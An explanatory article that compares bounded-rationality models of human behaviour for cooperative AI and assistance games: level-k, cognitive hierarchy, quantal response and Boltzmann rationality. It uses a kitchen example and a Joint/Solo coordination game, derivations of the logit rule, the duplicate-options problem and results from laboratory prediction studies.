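# Which bounded rationality models of humans should cooperative AI use?

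## Why does a cooperative AI need a model of the people it works with?

A cooperative AI acts alongside people toward something they want. It may be a robot that helps in a kitchen, a program that offers shortcuts to the folder someone is looking for, or a teammate in a video game. What it should do depends on the person's next action and goal, and it usually cannot observe either in advance. Designers therefore give it a human model, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action a person might take, given the situation and the person's goal.

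The crudest models of humans treat people as perfectly rational or as random. Models of bounded rationality lie between these extremes, and four families recur in work on games and AI: level-k, cognitive hierarchy, quantal response and noisy rationality (also called Boltzmann rationality). Economists and psychologists developed these ideas largely to explain how people choose in the laboratory, and AI researchers borrowed them to help the people making the choices.

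### A shared payoff does not settle what to do

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot and a person who make a meal together from bread, meat and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). At the start, the robot has no information about which dish the person wants, and the person cannot tell it. On each turn, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both score 1 if they end up with the right dish and 0 otherwise.

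The score is a payoff, a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. A policy specifies a player's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation that could arise. A best response is the action or policy with the highest expected payoff, given a prediction of what the other player will do. Players are in a Nash equilibrium when each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so nobody gains by changing their policy alone. The kitchen is a common-payoff game, meaning that all players receive the same payoff, so their only problem is to act well together.

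If the robot and the person each have two turns, neither can make either dish alone, since the sandwich takes three units and the soup four. If one does nothing, the other can't earn the point whatever they do, so doing nothing is as good a response as any. Both standing idle is therefore a Nash equilibrium, with a payoff of zero. There is also more than one good equilibrium. The robot can fetch the meat while the person fetches the bread, or they can swap, but if each follows a different arrangement they may end up with two portions of meat and no meal. The robot can't work out from the definition of equilibrium which arrangement this particular person has in mind, so it needs a prediction about the person.

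### Assistance games

An assistance game is a common-payoff game between a person and an AI in which only the person knows the goal at the start. The idea has two main sources, which treat the person differently.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) includes the user's policy in its description of the problem, along with the layout of the rooms and the effects of each action. The policy does not have to be optimal. The assistant observes the user's actions, updates the probability of each possible goal, and acts. Fern and colleagues initially assumed that users were nearly rational, meaning that they were more likely to take an action the better it served their goal. They tested the assistant with 12 computer science graduate students in an on-screen kitchen with eight recipes. Depending on how it compared its options, the assistant saved users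 an average of about 54% or 64% of their actions, relative to the minimum needed without help. The study was small, and it favoured the assumption because the model was meant for tasks that people find tedious but not difficult, where near-rationality is safest.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a second player alongside the robot. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, probabilities for how actions change the state, and a set of possible goals θ. Both players receive the same payoff R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and the goal, and both try to maximise its expected sum over time. The person gains when the robot learns θ, so they have a reason to teach the robot.

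When Malik and colleagues computed the best pair of policies for the person and the robot in the kitchen, the robot started with meat. A person who wanted soup then went straight for the tomatoes, while a person who wanted a sandwich did nothing for a turn. Pausing would waste time for someone cooking alone, but here the person teaches the robot by pausing, because the robot expects this from someone who wants a sandwich. In simulation, this pair always made the right dish, while a robot that assumed the person would act as if alone failed up to half the time.

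Computing the best pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, runs into two obstacles. The first is the number of possible pairs. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model each round as three steps: the person sees the goal and acts, the assistant sees only that action and acts, and both receive the payoff. With two possible dishes and four actions each, there are already 4,096 pairs of policies; with ten dishes, there are about 268 million. They found efficient algorithms that approach about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best pair's payoff over many rounds, and proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The second obstacle is that the designer controls only the assistant's policy, and a person who has never heard of the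 pause-means-sandwich convention will not follow it.

### From a game to a planning problem

The usual solution is to fix a model of the human and compute the AI's best response to it. The AI can then treat the person's moves as chance events with known probabilities, and the person's goal as a hidden fact about the world. The result is a planning problem for a single agent under uncertainty, which computer scientists call a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits Shah and colleagues (2020) with proving that the original problem, with the human model fixed, is equivalent to a POMDP.

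Suppose the robot's human model is of a person who cooks as if alone. In the two-dish kitchen, a person who wants soup is then equally likely to start with bread, meat or tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich is equally likely to start with bread or meat. The robot begins at even odds and sees the person take bread. It applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The person would go for bread with probability 1/2 if they were making a sandwich and 1/3 if they were making soup, so seeing them go for bread raises the probability of a sandwich from 50% to 60%. If they had gone for tomatoes instead, the probability of soup would have risen to 100%. The robot then compares plans such as "prepare bread now, and if the person goes for tomatoes next, add more tomatoes", and picks the one with the highest expected payoff under these probabilities.

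Such problems are still hard. Fern and colleagues proved that theirs is PSPACE-hard even when the effect of every action is certain, and computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems are intractable in general. In practice, they approximated a solution by calculating how good each action would be under each goal, as if the goal were about to become known, and averaging the results weighted by the probability of each goal. But the objective is now well defined, and many methods for single-agent planning apply to it.

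A fixed human model can describe a person who reacts to the robot's plan. Malik and colleagues showed that the method still works in this case, provided that the person's choice probabilities depend only on how good each action is given that plan. Perfect rationality meets this condition, and so do many models of imperfect choice.

### Three jobs for one model

A human model has three uses in these algorithms. It predicts the person's next action, so that the robot does not reach for the same pan. It also lets the AI use Bayes' rule to guess the person's goal from their actions. Finally, it serves as a simulated partner when designers train the AI's policy by trial and error, because training takes far more rounds than any volunteer would sit through. The AI then learns a best response to the simulated partner, even if real people behave differently.

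Some methods assist a person without inferring their goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains the assistant to increase the influence that the person's actions have over what happens next. This method still relies on the person's current behaviour.

No single ranking of human models holds for all three jobs. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) found that a human model with higher predictive accuracy can make a robot worse at guessing the person's goal. In an invented example, people who want a sandwich reach first for bread 60% of the time and for tomatoes 40%, and people who want soup do the reverse. Model A exaggerates the pattern to 90% and 10%, while model B has it slightly backwards, at 49% and 51%. Model B predicts better by cross-entropy, a standard score that is lower when a model gave more probability to what people really did.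 It scores 0.70 to model A's 0.98, because cross-entropy heavily penalises A's confident misses. Yet a robot that guesses the dish from the first ingredient is right 60% of the time with model A and only 40% with model B. Prediction depends on the probability a model gives the real action under the real goal, whereas inference depends on how that probability compares with the action's probability under the other goals.

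A model that predicts people's actions well is also not necessarily a good training partner for an AI. In the Minecraft building game that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the programs that best predicted players' next actions built houses more slowly than the players did.

### Neither perfect nor random

Pure randomness fails as a human model because a robot using it can't learn what a person wants by watching them. If every action is equally likely whatever the person wants, Bayes' rule leaves the robot's probabilities unchanged.

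The assumption of perfect rationality fails less obviously. In the kitchen, a robot that makes this assumption gives zero probability to someone who wants a sandwich picking up a tomato. Real people sometimes do this by mistake, and may put the tomato back a second later. By then the robot has ruled out the sandwich, and no later evidence, such as the person picking up bread, can raise a probability of zero. If the model instead assumes that people making sandwiches take a tomato by mistake one time in ten, seeing the person pick one up lowers the probability of a sandwich from 50% to 23%, and later evidence can raise it again.

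Advice runs into a similar problem. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user can take a safe option worth 0.5 or go on to a second choice between options worth 1 and −1. A perfect player would go on and choose the 1. An inexperienced user left alone takes the safe option, and would pick at random at the second choice. An assistant recommends perfect play at every step, and the user accepts each suggestion with probability α. The average payoff is (1 − α)/2 + α², which beats the user's unaided 0.5 only if α is above one half. At α = 1/4, it is about 0.44. The advice would be right for a perfect player, but when this user follows it past the safe option, they still pick the losing option 37.5% of the time. Going on is therefore worth only 0.25 to them on average, half the value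 of the safe option.

The idea that a theory of choice should start from people's limits goes back to Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist whose work in the 1950s gave bounded rationality its name. Simon argued that people have limited information, time and ability to calculate, so they tend to settle for an option that is good enough. Although the four families are called bounded rationality models, they use only part of Simon's account. Their players still compare payoffs and lean toward the better option, and the models relax perfect rationality in just two ways.

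One departure from perfect rationality is noise in choosing. People usually pick good actions but sometimes err, and they make serious errors less often than minor ones. Quantal response describes this in games, and noisy rationality applies the same rule to one person's actions or plans. The other departure is limited reasoning about others. A perfectly rational player in equilibrium has followed the question "what will they do, given what they think I will do?" without limit, while most people stop after a step or two. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models describe players who stop early.

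Modeling a person as more rational does not make up for ignoring that they anticipate the robot's reaction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with an example in which a person and a robot are halfway through building one of two shapes. The shape the person wants requires the next block to go at the side, while the other shape allows the side or the top. The robot's model of the person has an adjustable precision, from random to perfect choice, but it describes someone who builds as if alone. The person puts a block at the side. At perfect precision, that move has probability 1 under the right shape and 1/2 under the wrong one, so it can at most double the odds on the right shape. A robot that initially gives the right shape a 25% probability therefore ends at 40% and completes the wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts below one third, no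 move the person can make will stop it, however rational it takes the person to be. If the robot instead models the person as picking moves with its reaction in mind, the same block at the side is enough to identify the goal.

People are also imperfect in ways that fit under neither heading. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated a user who repeatedly chose among options while still learning which gave the highest reward. An assistant that treated this user as a noisy but otherwise optimal chooser could do worse than no assistant. A person who does not yet know what they like is not making noisy choices toward a settled goal, and none of the four families, in its standard form, accounts for learning.

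## How does each of the four models predict what a person will do?

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy players choose the best response to their expectations about the other players, which may be wrong, while players in quantal response equilibrium have correct expectations but respond noisily (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021, *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*). Noisy rationality does not specify what a person expects others to do.

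A game small enough to solve by hand shows how far apart the predictions can be. A person and an AI each choose, at the same moment and without talking, whether to work on a task jointly or solo. Both receive the payoff in this table:

| | AI: Joint | AI: Solo |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: Joint** | 10 | 0 |
| **Person: Solo** | 4 | 7 |

Both choosing Joint is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing Solo. If the person thinks the AI will choose Joint with probability q, they expect 10q from Joint and 4q + 7(1 − q) from Solo, so Joint is better for them when q is above 7/13, or about 54%. If the person chooses Joint with probability p, the AI expects 10p + 4(1 − p) from Joint and 7(1 − p) from Solo, so it should choose Joint when p is above 3/13, or about 23%. The AI therefore needs only p from its human model.

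### Level-k

Level-k grew out of experiments on guessing games. In the best-known one, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to guess at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. Someone who expects the others to guess 33 guesses 22. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0, but *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that the average is typically between 20 and 35. In the mid-1990s the economists Rosemarie Nagel, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson explained such results by supposing that people stop after one or two steps of this reasoning.

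A level-0 player does not think about the other players at all, and in most versions chooses every available action with equal probability. For every level k from 1 upward,

level-k choice = best response to a partner at level k − 1

If several actions are equally good, the player picks among them at random.

In the Joint/Solo game, a level-1 person expects the AI to choose at random. Joint is then worth 5 and Solo 5.5, so they choose Solo. A level-2 person expects a level-1 AI. That AI would expect a random person, for whom Joint is worth 7 and Solo 3.5, and would choose Joint, so the level-2 person chooses Joint as well. A level-3 person expects a level-2 AI, which would expect a level-1 person's Solo and choose Solo itself, so the level-3 person goes back to Solo. The choices alternate in this way forever. (The AI's levels here are only the person's beliefs about it. The real AI can follow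 any policy it likes.)

This is a problem for a designer because it is hard to tell from outside whether someone reasons two steps ahead or three, and here the two cases call for opposite actions from the AI. Camerer and colleagues found the same kind of cycling when they applied level-k to a market-entry game, and counted it against the model.

Exact level-k also gives zero probability to any action that isn't a best response, so a single mistake permanently rules out the right hypothesis, as it did in the kitchen. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) uses a version with errors. A level-k player chooses a best response with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the remaining actions at random, and players don't expect others to make these errors. The prediction for a whole population is the average of the predictions for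 levels 0, 1 and 2, weighted by the share of people at each level. The weakness of this version is that all errors are equally likely. With ε at 10%, a level-1 person chooses Joint 10% of the time, whether that loses them half a point or fifty.

### Cognitive hierarchy

Camerer and colleagues proposed that a level-k player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. In their model, the share of people at each level follows a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, the mean level τ:

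f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

A level-k player knows the relative shares of the levels below but believes that nobody else thinks as far ahead as they do. They expect to meet a level-h partner, for any h below k, with probability

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

and choose a best response to that mixture.

The model uses a Poisson distribution because each extra step of reasoning requires all the calculations of the steps before it, plus one more. If working memory limits how many steps people take, the ratio of people at level k to people at level k − 1 should fall as k rises. In the Poisson distribution this ratio, f(k)/f(k − 1), is τ/k, which does fall. The distribution is a convenient choice more than a psychological finding, although Camerer and colleagues reported that letting every share vary freely improved the fit very little in most of the data they checked.

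If τ is 0.73, the middle of a range that Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted to laboratory play, about 48.2% of people are at level 0, 35.2% at level 1 and 16.6% at level 2 or above. Level-1 people choose Solo, as before. A level-2 person thinks there is a 58% chance that the AI is choosing at random and a 42% chance that it is a level-1 AI, which would choose Joint. The person therefore sees a 71% chance that the AI will choose Joint, which is above the 54% they need to choose Joint themselves, so they do.

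What happens at level 3 depends on what a level-2 AI would do. It would expect Joint from the person with probability 29%, which is above its own threshold of 23%, so it too would choose Joint. At level 2, then, both players choose their part of an equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues proved that once this happens, every higher level does the same, so the cycle stops. The chance that a person drawn from this population chooses Joint is

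0.482 × 1/2 + 0.352 × 0 + 0.166 × 1 ≈ 0.41

More than half of that 41% comes from level-0 people, who choose at random. They are the model's only source of noise, and they give every action a nonzero probability. The result is also sensitive to the mean level. At a mean of 1.5, which Camerer and colleagues suggested for general use, the chance of Joint is 55%.

The mixture also makes a cognitive hierarchy player's beliefs more accurate as k rises, because they cover more of the real distribution of players, whereas a level-k player's beliefs become less accurate. A level-6 player, for example, is certain of meeting someone at level 5, though hardly anybody is at that level.

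### Quantal response

A level-1 person chooses Solo every time because 5.5 is more than 5. Real people facing such a small difference would presumably choose Joint fairly often, and they would do so less if the difference were larger. The usual formula for this is the logit rule:

P(a) = exp(λ u(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ u(b))

u(a) is the payoff the person expects from action a, the sum is over all available actions, and λ is the precision. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. With two options, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(λ × the difference in expected payoff). At λ = 0.5, an advantage of 2 points gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and an advantage of 6 points gives odds of about 20 to 1. For someone who expects the AI to choose at random, Solo's expected payoff is half a point higher, so they choose Joint about 44% of the time.

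Suppose people misjudge the value of each option by a random amount and then choose whichever looks best. If their errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their choices follow the logit rule exactly. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) showed that without further assumptions about the errors, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game of simultaneous choices. The logit form leaves only λ to adjust, so some behaviour would contradict the model.

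The rule on its own does not say what people expect of each other. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, closed the gap by requiring expectations to be correct: each player gives a quantal response to the others' actual, noisy behaviour. In the Joint/Solo game, this means finding values of p and q that satisfy two equations at once:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(13q − 7)))

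q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(13p − 3)))

The terms 13q − 7 and 13p − 3 are how much better Joint is than Solo for the person and for the AI. One way to find the solution is to start with two players who each expect the other to choose at random, then repeatedly adjust each player's choice probabilities in response to the other's. At λ = 0.5, the person begins by choosing Joint 44% of the time and the AI 85%. Because the AI is likely to choose Joint, the person chooses it more often, which makes it more attractive to the AI. They settle at 95% for the person and 99% for the AI.

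So with the same amount of noise, the prediction is 44% if the person expects a random partner and 95% if they understand the one they have. For a new user of an AI, 95% looks optimistic. It is more plausible that a person has correct expectations of the AI after long practice with it.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists, and that the logit version approaches Nash equilibria as λ grows. There can be more than one, and the standard way to choose is to start at λ = 0, where everyone chooses at random, and follow the equilibrium continuously as λ rises. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that in games like this one, with two players and two options each, the path leads to the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, roughly the safer one for players who are unsure of each other. Here, that equilibrium is both players choosing Joint. An AI that uses this model therefore gets one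 prediction, where Nash equilibrium gives two, but the prediction depends partly on a convention for choosing among equilibria.

### Noisy rationality

Noisy rationality uses the logit rule, with u(a) replaced by the value of an action or plan to the person. AI researchers arrived at this rule by a different route, through the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that people choose each option with probability proportional to some positive measure of how desirable it is. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that making desirability an exponential function of reward turns Luce's proposal into the logit rule. The name "Boltzmann" comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy.

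The rule doesn't include a theory of other players, so an AI that uses it in a game has to supply one. In the Joint/Solo game at λ = 0.5, a noisily rational person chooses Joint 3% of the time if they expect the AI to choose Solo, 44% if they expect it to choose at random, and 95% if they expect it to choose Joint. The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on what the AI assumes the person expects. The lack of a theory of other players matters little in tasks where a robot mostly watches someone else work.

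When a task has several steps, the designer also has to decide what the noise applies to. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give two versions. One concerns single actions:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(λ Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the total payoff that the person expects if they take action a in situation s and then carry on. The other concerns whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of actions from start to finish:

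P(ξ) ∝ exp(λ R(ξ))

where R(ξ) is the total reward of trajectory ξ. (Some researchers apply the rule to entire policies instead.)

These models can make different predictions even in a tiny problem. In Dieckow and Murena's example, a user either accepts a safe option worth 0.5 or goes on to a second choice between 1 and −1. Here, λ = 1.

- **Actions, assuming perfect play later.** Going on is worth 1, so the user goes on 62% of the time.
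- **Actions, allowing for later mistakes.** At the second choice the user would pick the 1 about 88% of the time. Going on is therefore worth only 0.76, and they do it 57% of the time. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this version from the one above.
- **Whole trajectories.** There are three, worth 0.5, 1 and −1. Two of them involve going on, and their probabilities add up to 65%.

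The trajectory version gives the highest figure because it counts the two ways of continuing separately. Someone who chose step by step would make the same choices if they valued the second decision at 1.13, more than the 1 that perfect play could earn there. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) interprets the extra value as a premium for being able to choose. That may suit an artificial agent, but allowing for later mistakes seems to describe a nervous beginner better. In economics, *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) makes the same allowance when it extends quantal response equilibrium to games with several moves. It treats a player's separate decisions as if different agents made them, each of whom expects noise from the others.

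Jeon and colleagues apply the rule to options other than physical movements, including corrections, spoken instructions and use of the off switch. A person with an off switch can stop the robot or let it continue, and each option leads to a particular trajectory for the robot. If the person switches it off, the robot puts the rewards of those trajectories into the formula and infers that continuing was probably worse than stopping.

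### Why exponentials?

The logit rule is easy to compute, which explains some of its popularity. There are also several arguments for it, and one connects it to Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option. Jeon and colleagues represent such a person as someone whose average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice fit that description. To avoid building in further assumptions, they take the pattern with the greatest entropy, which is a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

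maximise −Σ P(a) log P(a)

subject to Σ P(a) r(a) = r_max − ε and Σ P(a) = 1

Here r(a) is the reward of option a and r_max is the highest reward on offer. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a multiplier to each constraint. If λ is the multiplier on the reward constraint, setting the derivative with respect to each P(a) to zero gives

log P(a) = λ r(a) + constant

and taking exponentials gives P(a) ∝ exp(λ r(a)), which is the logit rule. The larger the shortfall ε, the smaller λ has to be.

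Suppose a person expects the AI to choose Joint, so Joint is worth 10 and Solo 4. If they lose 1 point on average through mistakes, they choose Solo one time in six, which corresponds to λ = ln(5)/6, or about 0.27. With two options, the average loss alone determines the probabilities. Entropy matters when there are three or more, because many patterns of mistakes can then produce the same average loss.

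Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent holds only for satisficing in this averaged sense. Simon's satisficer stops searching once an option clears a threshold and has no reason to favour the best of several acceptable options, while a logit chooser is always most likely to choose the best. Modellers can also use the derivation to decide what to assume when they know only a person's average loss. Experiments would have to establish whether people actually distribute their mistakes this way.

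Evans and Prokopenko use another derivation, from Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, in which thinking has a cost. The person starts with default probabilities p₀(a), perhaps from habit, and moving away from them takes effort:

maximise Σ P(a) u(a) − (1/λ) Σ P(a) log [P(a) / p₀(a)]

The solution is P(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(λ u(a)). If every action is equally likely by default, this is the ordinary logit rule. With a random partner and λ = 0.5, a person who is used to choosing Joint three times in four chooses it 70% of the time, while someone with no habit would choose it 44% of the time. This version is useful for an assistant because people repeat what worked before, and an assistant using a model without p₀ would mistake the habit for a preference.

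Pitis starts from a consistency requirement, a form of what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. How much likelier one action is than another should depend only on the difference between their values, whatever else is available. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of two actions' probabilities when their values differ by d. With three actions A, B and C, the ratio of A to C must equal the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C, so

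ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂)

If better actions must also be more likely, only exponential functions, ψ(d) = exp(λd), satisfy the requirement. The argument needs at least three actions, so it does not single out the logit rule in the Joint/Solo game. Pitis also offers the requirement as a standard for designing agents, and people do violate it.

Several independent justifications lead to the same formula, which is a good reason to make it the default. This is weaker evidence that the formula describes people, because each justification relies on a different idealisation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists most of these justifications but still argues for richer models, partly because human motivation does not reduce to a single scale of utility.

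### Noise at every level

Two models combine limited reasoning with noisy choice. One is quantal level-k, Wright and Leyton-Brown's name for a model that Stahl and Wilson introduced in 1994. Level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players give a quantal response to level 0, and level-2 players give a quantal response to what they believe about level 1. The full model has five parameters: the shares of people at levels 1 and 2, a precision for each of those levels, and the precision that level-2 players attribute, perhaps wrongly, to level-1 players.

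With a single precision of 0.5 throughout, the chance that the person chooses Joint is 44% at level 1, 88% at level 2 and 84% at level 3. By level 4 it is 95%, the same as in quantal response equilibrium. The large swings of exact level-k almost disappear because, at this precision, a small preference at one level no longer becomes a certainty at the next. A level-1 person leans only slightly toward Solo, so a level-2 AI still chooses Joint 79% of the time, and a level-3 person has good reason to join it.

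Quantal cognitive hierarchy changes the beliefs in the same way that cognitive hierarchy changes level-k. If π_h is the behaviour of a level-h player, then

π_k = quantal response to Σ_{h<k} g_k(h) π_h

In the simplest version, levels follow a Poisson distribution, everyone has the same precision, and players know how noisy the lower levels are. That leaves two parameters, τ and λ. With τ = 0.73 and λ = 0.5, the chance that a person chooses Joint is about 51%. As λ grows without limit, the model becomes ordinary cognitive hierarchy, and the chance returns to 41%.

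Evans and Prokopenko go further and let precision shrink with each additional step of reasoning, arguing that reasoning about someone else's reasoning gets harder the deeper it goes. Their model also has two parameters, one for precision and one for how fast it declines.

The table shows what each model implies for the AI. The last column is the payoff the AI would expect if the model were right.

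| Human model | Chance of Joint | AI's best response | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 or level-3 | 0% | Solo | 7 |
| Level-2 | 100% | Joint | 10 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 0.73 | 41% | Joint | 6.4 |
| Logit response to a random partner, λ = 0.5 | 44% | Joint | 6.6 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 0.5 | 95% | Joint | 9.7 |
| Quantal level-2, λ = 0.5 | 88% | Joint | 9.3 |
| Quantal level-3, λ = 0.5 | 84% | Joint | 9.0 |
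| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, τ = 0.73, λ = 0.5 | 51% | Joint | 7.0 |

If the AI predicts a 41% to 100% chance that the person will choose Joint, it chooses Joint too, so its prediction could be badly wrong within that range without lowering its payoff. An error lowers the payoff when the predicted and true chances fall on opposite sides of the 23% threshold. Suppose the AI assumes a level-1 person when the cognitive hierarchy figure of 41% is correct. It chooses Solo and expects 7, but averages only about 4.1, when Joint would have averaged 6.4. The opposite mistake, choosing Joint with someone who is certain to choose Solo, earns 4 instead of 7. The worst outcome in the game occurs when the person chooses Joint and the AI chooses Solo, so even a modest chance that the person will choose Joint should be enough for the AI to choose it too.

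### Precision has no meaning without a payoff scale

Multiplying every payoff in the game by ten, as if the players were counting in pence instead of ten-pence coins, changes the prediction even though nothing real has changed. Against a random partner, Solo is now better by 5 units instead of 0.5, so at λ = 0.5 the predicted chance of Joint falls from 44% to about 8%. The modeller has to divide λ by ten to recover the original prediction. Adding a constant to every payoff makes no difference, because only the gaps between payoffs matter.

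Level-k and cognitive hierarchy do not have this problem, because rescaling the payoffs doesn't change which response is best. In quantal response equilibrium, rescaling can change the number of equilibria as well as the percentages. Doubling the payoffs at λ = 0.5 has the same effect as raising λ to 1, where the Joint/Solo game has another equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the person almost never chooses Joint and the AI chooses it about 5% of the time.

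Wright and Leyton-Brown call the dependence on scale problematic, because in standard utility theory multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant does not change the preferences they represent. They add that the dependence makes sense if people play differently when more is at stake. That seems likely up to a point, since people presumably take more care over a hundred pounds than over one. But stating the same sum in pence instead of pounds does not make them take more care.

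An assistant can infer only the product of λ and the scale of a person's rewards from their choices, as Pitis points out. It may therefore be unable to tell someone who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly from someone who cares little but chooses carefully. A designer who reuses a value of λ from one task in another has to make sure that a point of reward is worth the same in both.

### Duplicate options

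Suppose a commuter likes a red bus and a car equally, so the logit rule gives each a probability of 1/2. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The rule now gives each of the three options 1/3, so the chance of taking a bus rises to 2/3, even though a new bus color should not make the commuter less likely to take the car. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960. The problem comes from the consistency requirement that Pitis uses to derive the rule. It keeps the ratio of the red bus's probability to the car's the same when the blue bus is added, so the blue bus must lower both.

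In the Joint/Solo game with a random partner and λ = 0.5, giving the person two identical buttons for Joint raises the predicted chance that they choose Joint from 44% to 61%. Pitis gives an example with language models. If a program chooses among eleven equally good replies, and ten of them are paraphrases of the same message, the rule gives that message about 91% of the probability.

The problem is common in robotics, because there are countless slightly different ways to reach for a cup. Bobu and colleagues tested the Boltzmann model's predictions by asking people online to choose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group of 37 people had one path on the left and three similar ones on the right, and 41% went left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23%. The researchers' own model, LESS, divides the weight of each path by the number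 of similar paths, and predicted no change from 47.5%. The 41% result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With so few people, the experiment can't rule out a small effect of duplicates, but it suggests that the Boltzmann model greatly exaggerates that effect.

The same flaw distorts what a robot learns from demonstrations. The Boltzmann model gives a path with many similar alternatives a low probability even under the right goal, so the robot learns too little when a person chooses such a path, and too much when they choose one with few similar alternatives. LESS corrects for this, but it did not always help. When Bobu and colleagues pooled demonstrations from 12 people, the robot's inferences varied more with the set of alternative paths it considered under LESS than under the Boltzmann model.

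An older remedy, from the economist Daniel McFadden, is nested logit. The modeller groups similar options into nests, and the person first picks a nest and then an option inside it. The model has one precision, μ, for choosing between nests and another, λ, for choosing within them. A duplicate multiplies the weight of its nest by 2^(μ/λ). When the two precisions are equal, this factor is 2 and the model is ordinary logit. When λ is much larger than μ, the factor is close to 1, so the duplicate has little effect.

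Both remedies require someone to decide which options count as similar, and people may not see them the same way. Cundy and Filan describe a traveller who chooses between walking and a taxi without considering a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. A robot that includes the bicycle among the options may conclude that the traveller enjoys taxis.

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy also have the duplicates problem because their level-0 player chooses at random. If the AI has two identical Joint buttons instead of one, a level-0 AI presses a Joint button with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. This is above the 54% at which the person should switch, so a level-1 person now chooses Joint instead of Solo.

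## Which model best predicts play in laboratory games?

In the Joint/Solo game, the predicted chance that a person chooses Joint ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on the model. Economists have recorded how people play small games like this one for decades, and two large studies have used such records to compare the models. In the first, models that combine limited reasoning with noisy choice made the best predictions. In the second, the amount of noise and how it changed from game to game mattered far more than how many steps ahead people reasoned.

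### Ten datasets and 142 games

Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten published sets of experimental data, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. In most of the games each player had three actions. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and scored it on the remaining tenth, rotating until every game had been used for testing. They repeated this nine more times with different random splits. Testing on held-out games matters because a flexible model can match the games used to fit it and still predict others poorly. Within a dataset, the models' ranking was the same on fitted and held-out games only 45% of the time.

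The score is the base-10 logarithm of how many times more probable the model made people's actual choices than random guessing did. Cognitive hierarchy scored about 90 on the pooled data, so it made the choices about 10^90 times more probable. That score covers a tenth of the data, or about 1,386 choices, so the model gave the typical choice about 16% more probability than guessing would.

Level-k (in the version with errors) and cognitive hierarchy predicted play almost equally well on most datasets. The models differ in whether players think only about the level just below their own or about all lower levels. This difference mattered little, presumably because the models agree about levels 0 and 1, where most people seem to be.

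The comparison between limited reasoning and noise was also inconclusive. Wright and Leyton-Brown tested two models with noise but no fixed limit on reasoning, quantal response equilibrium and "noisy introspection" (in which each further step of reasoning about the other player is noisier than the last). Both predicted significantly better than level-k and cognitive hierarchy on five datasets and significantly worse on five others, including the pooled one. The results may be mixed partly because the two kinds of model are more closely related than they appear. In *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) proved that cognitive hierarchy is a limiting case of a quantal response model in which people differ in precision and cannot imagine anyone much more precise than themselves. In their experiments, the two approaches fitted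 about equally well in most games.

Quantal level-k, which includes both limited reasoning and noise, predicted play best among the established models. On most datasets, no other model predicted significantly better. If limited reasoning and noise are separate features of human behavior, a model with both should predict better than a model with only one.

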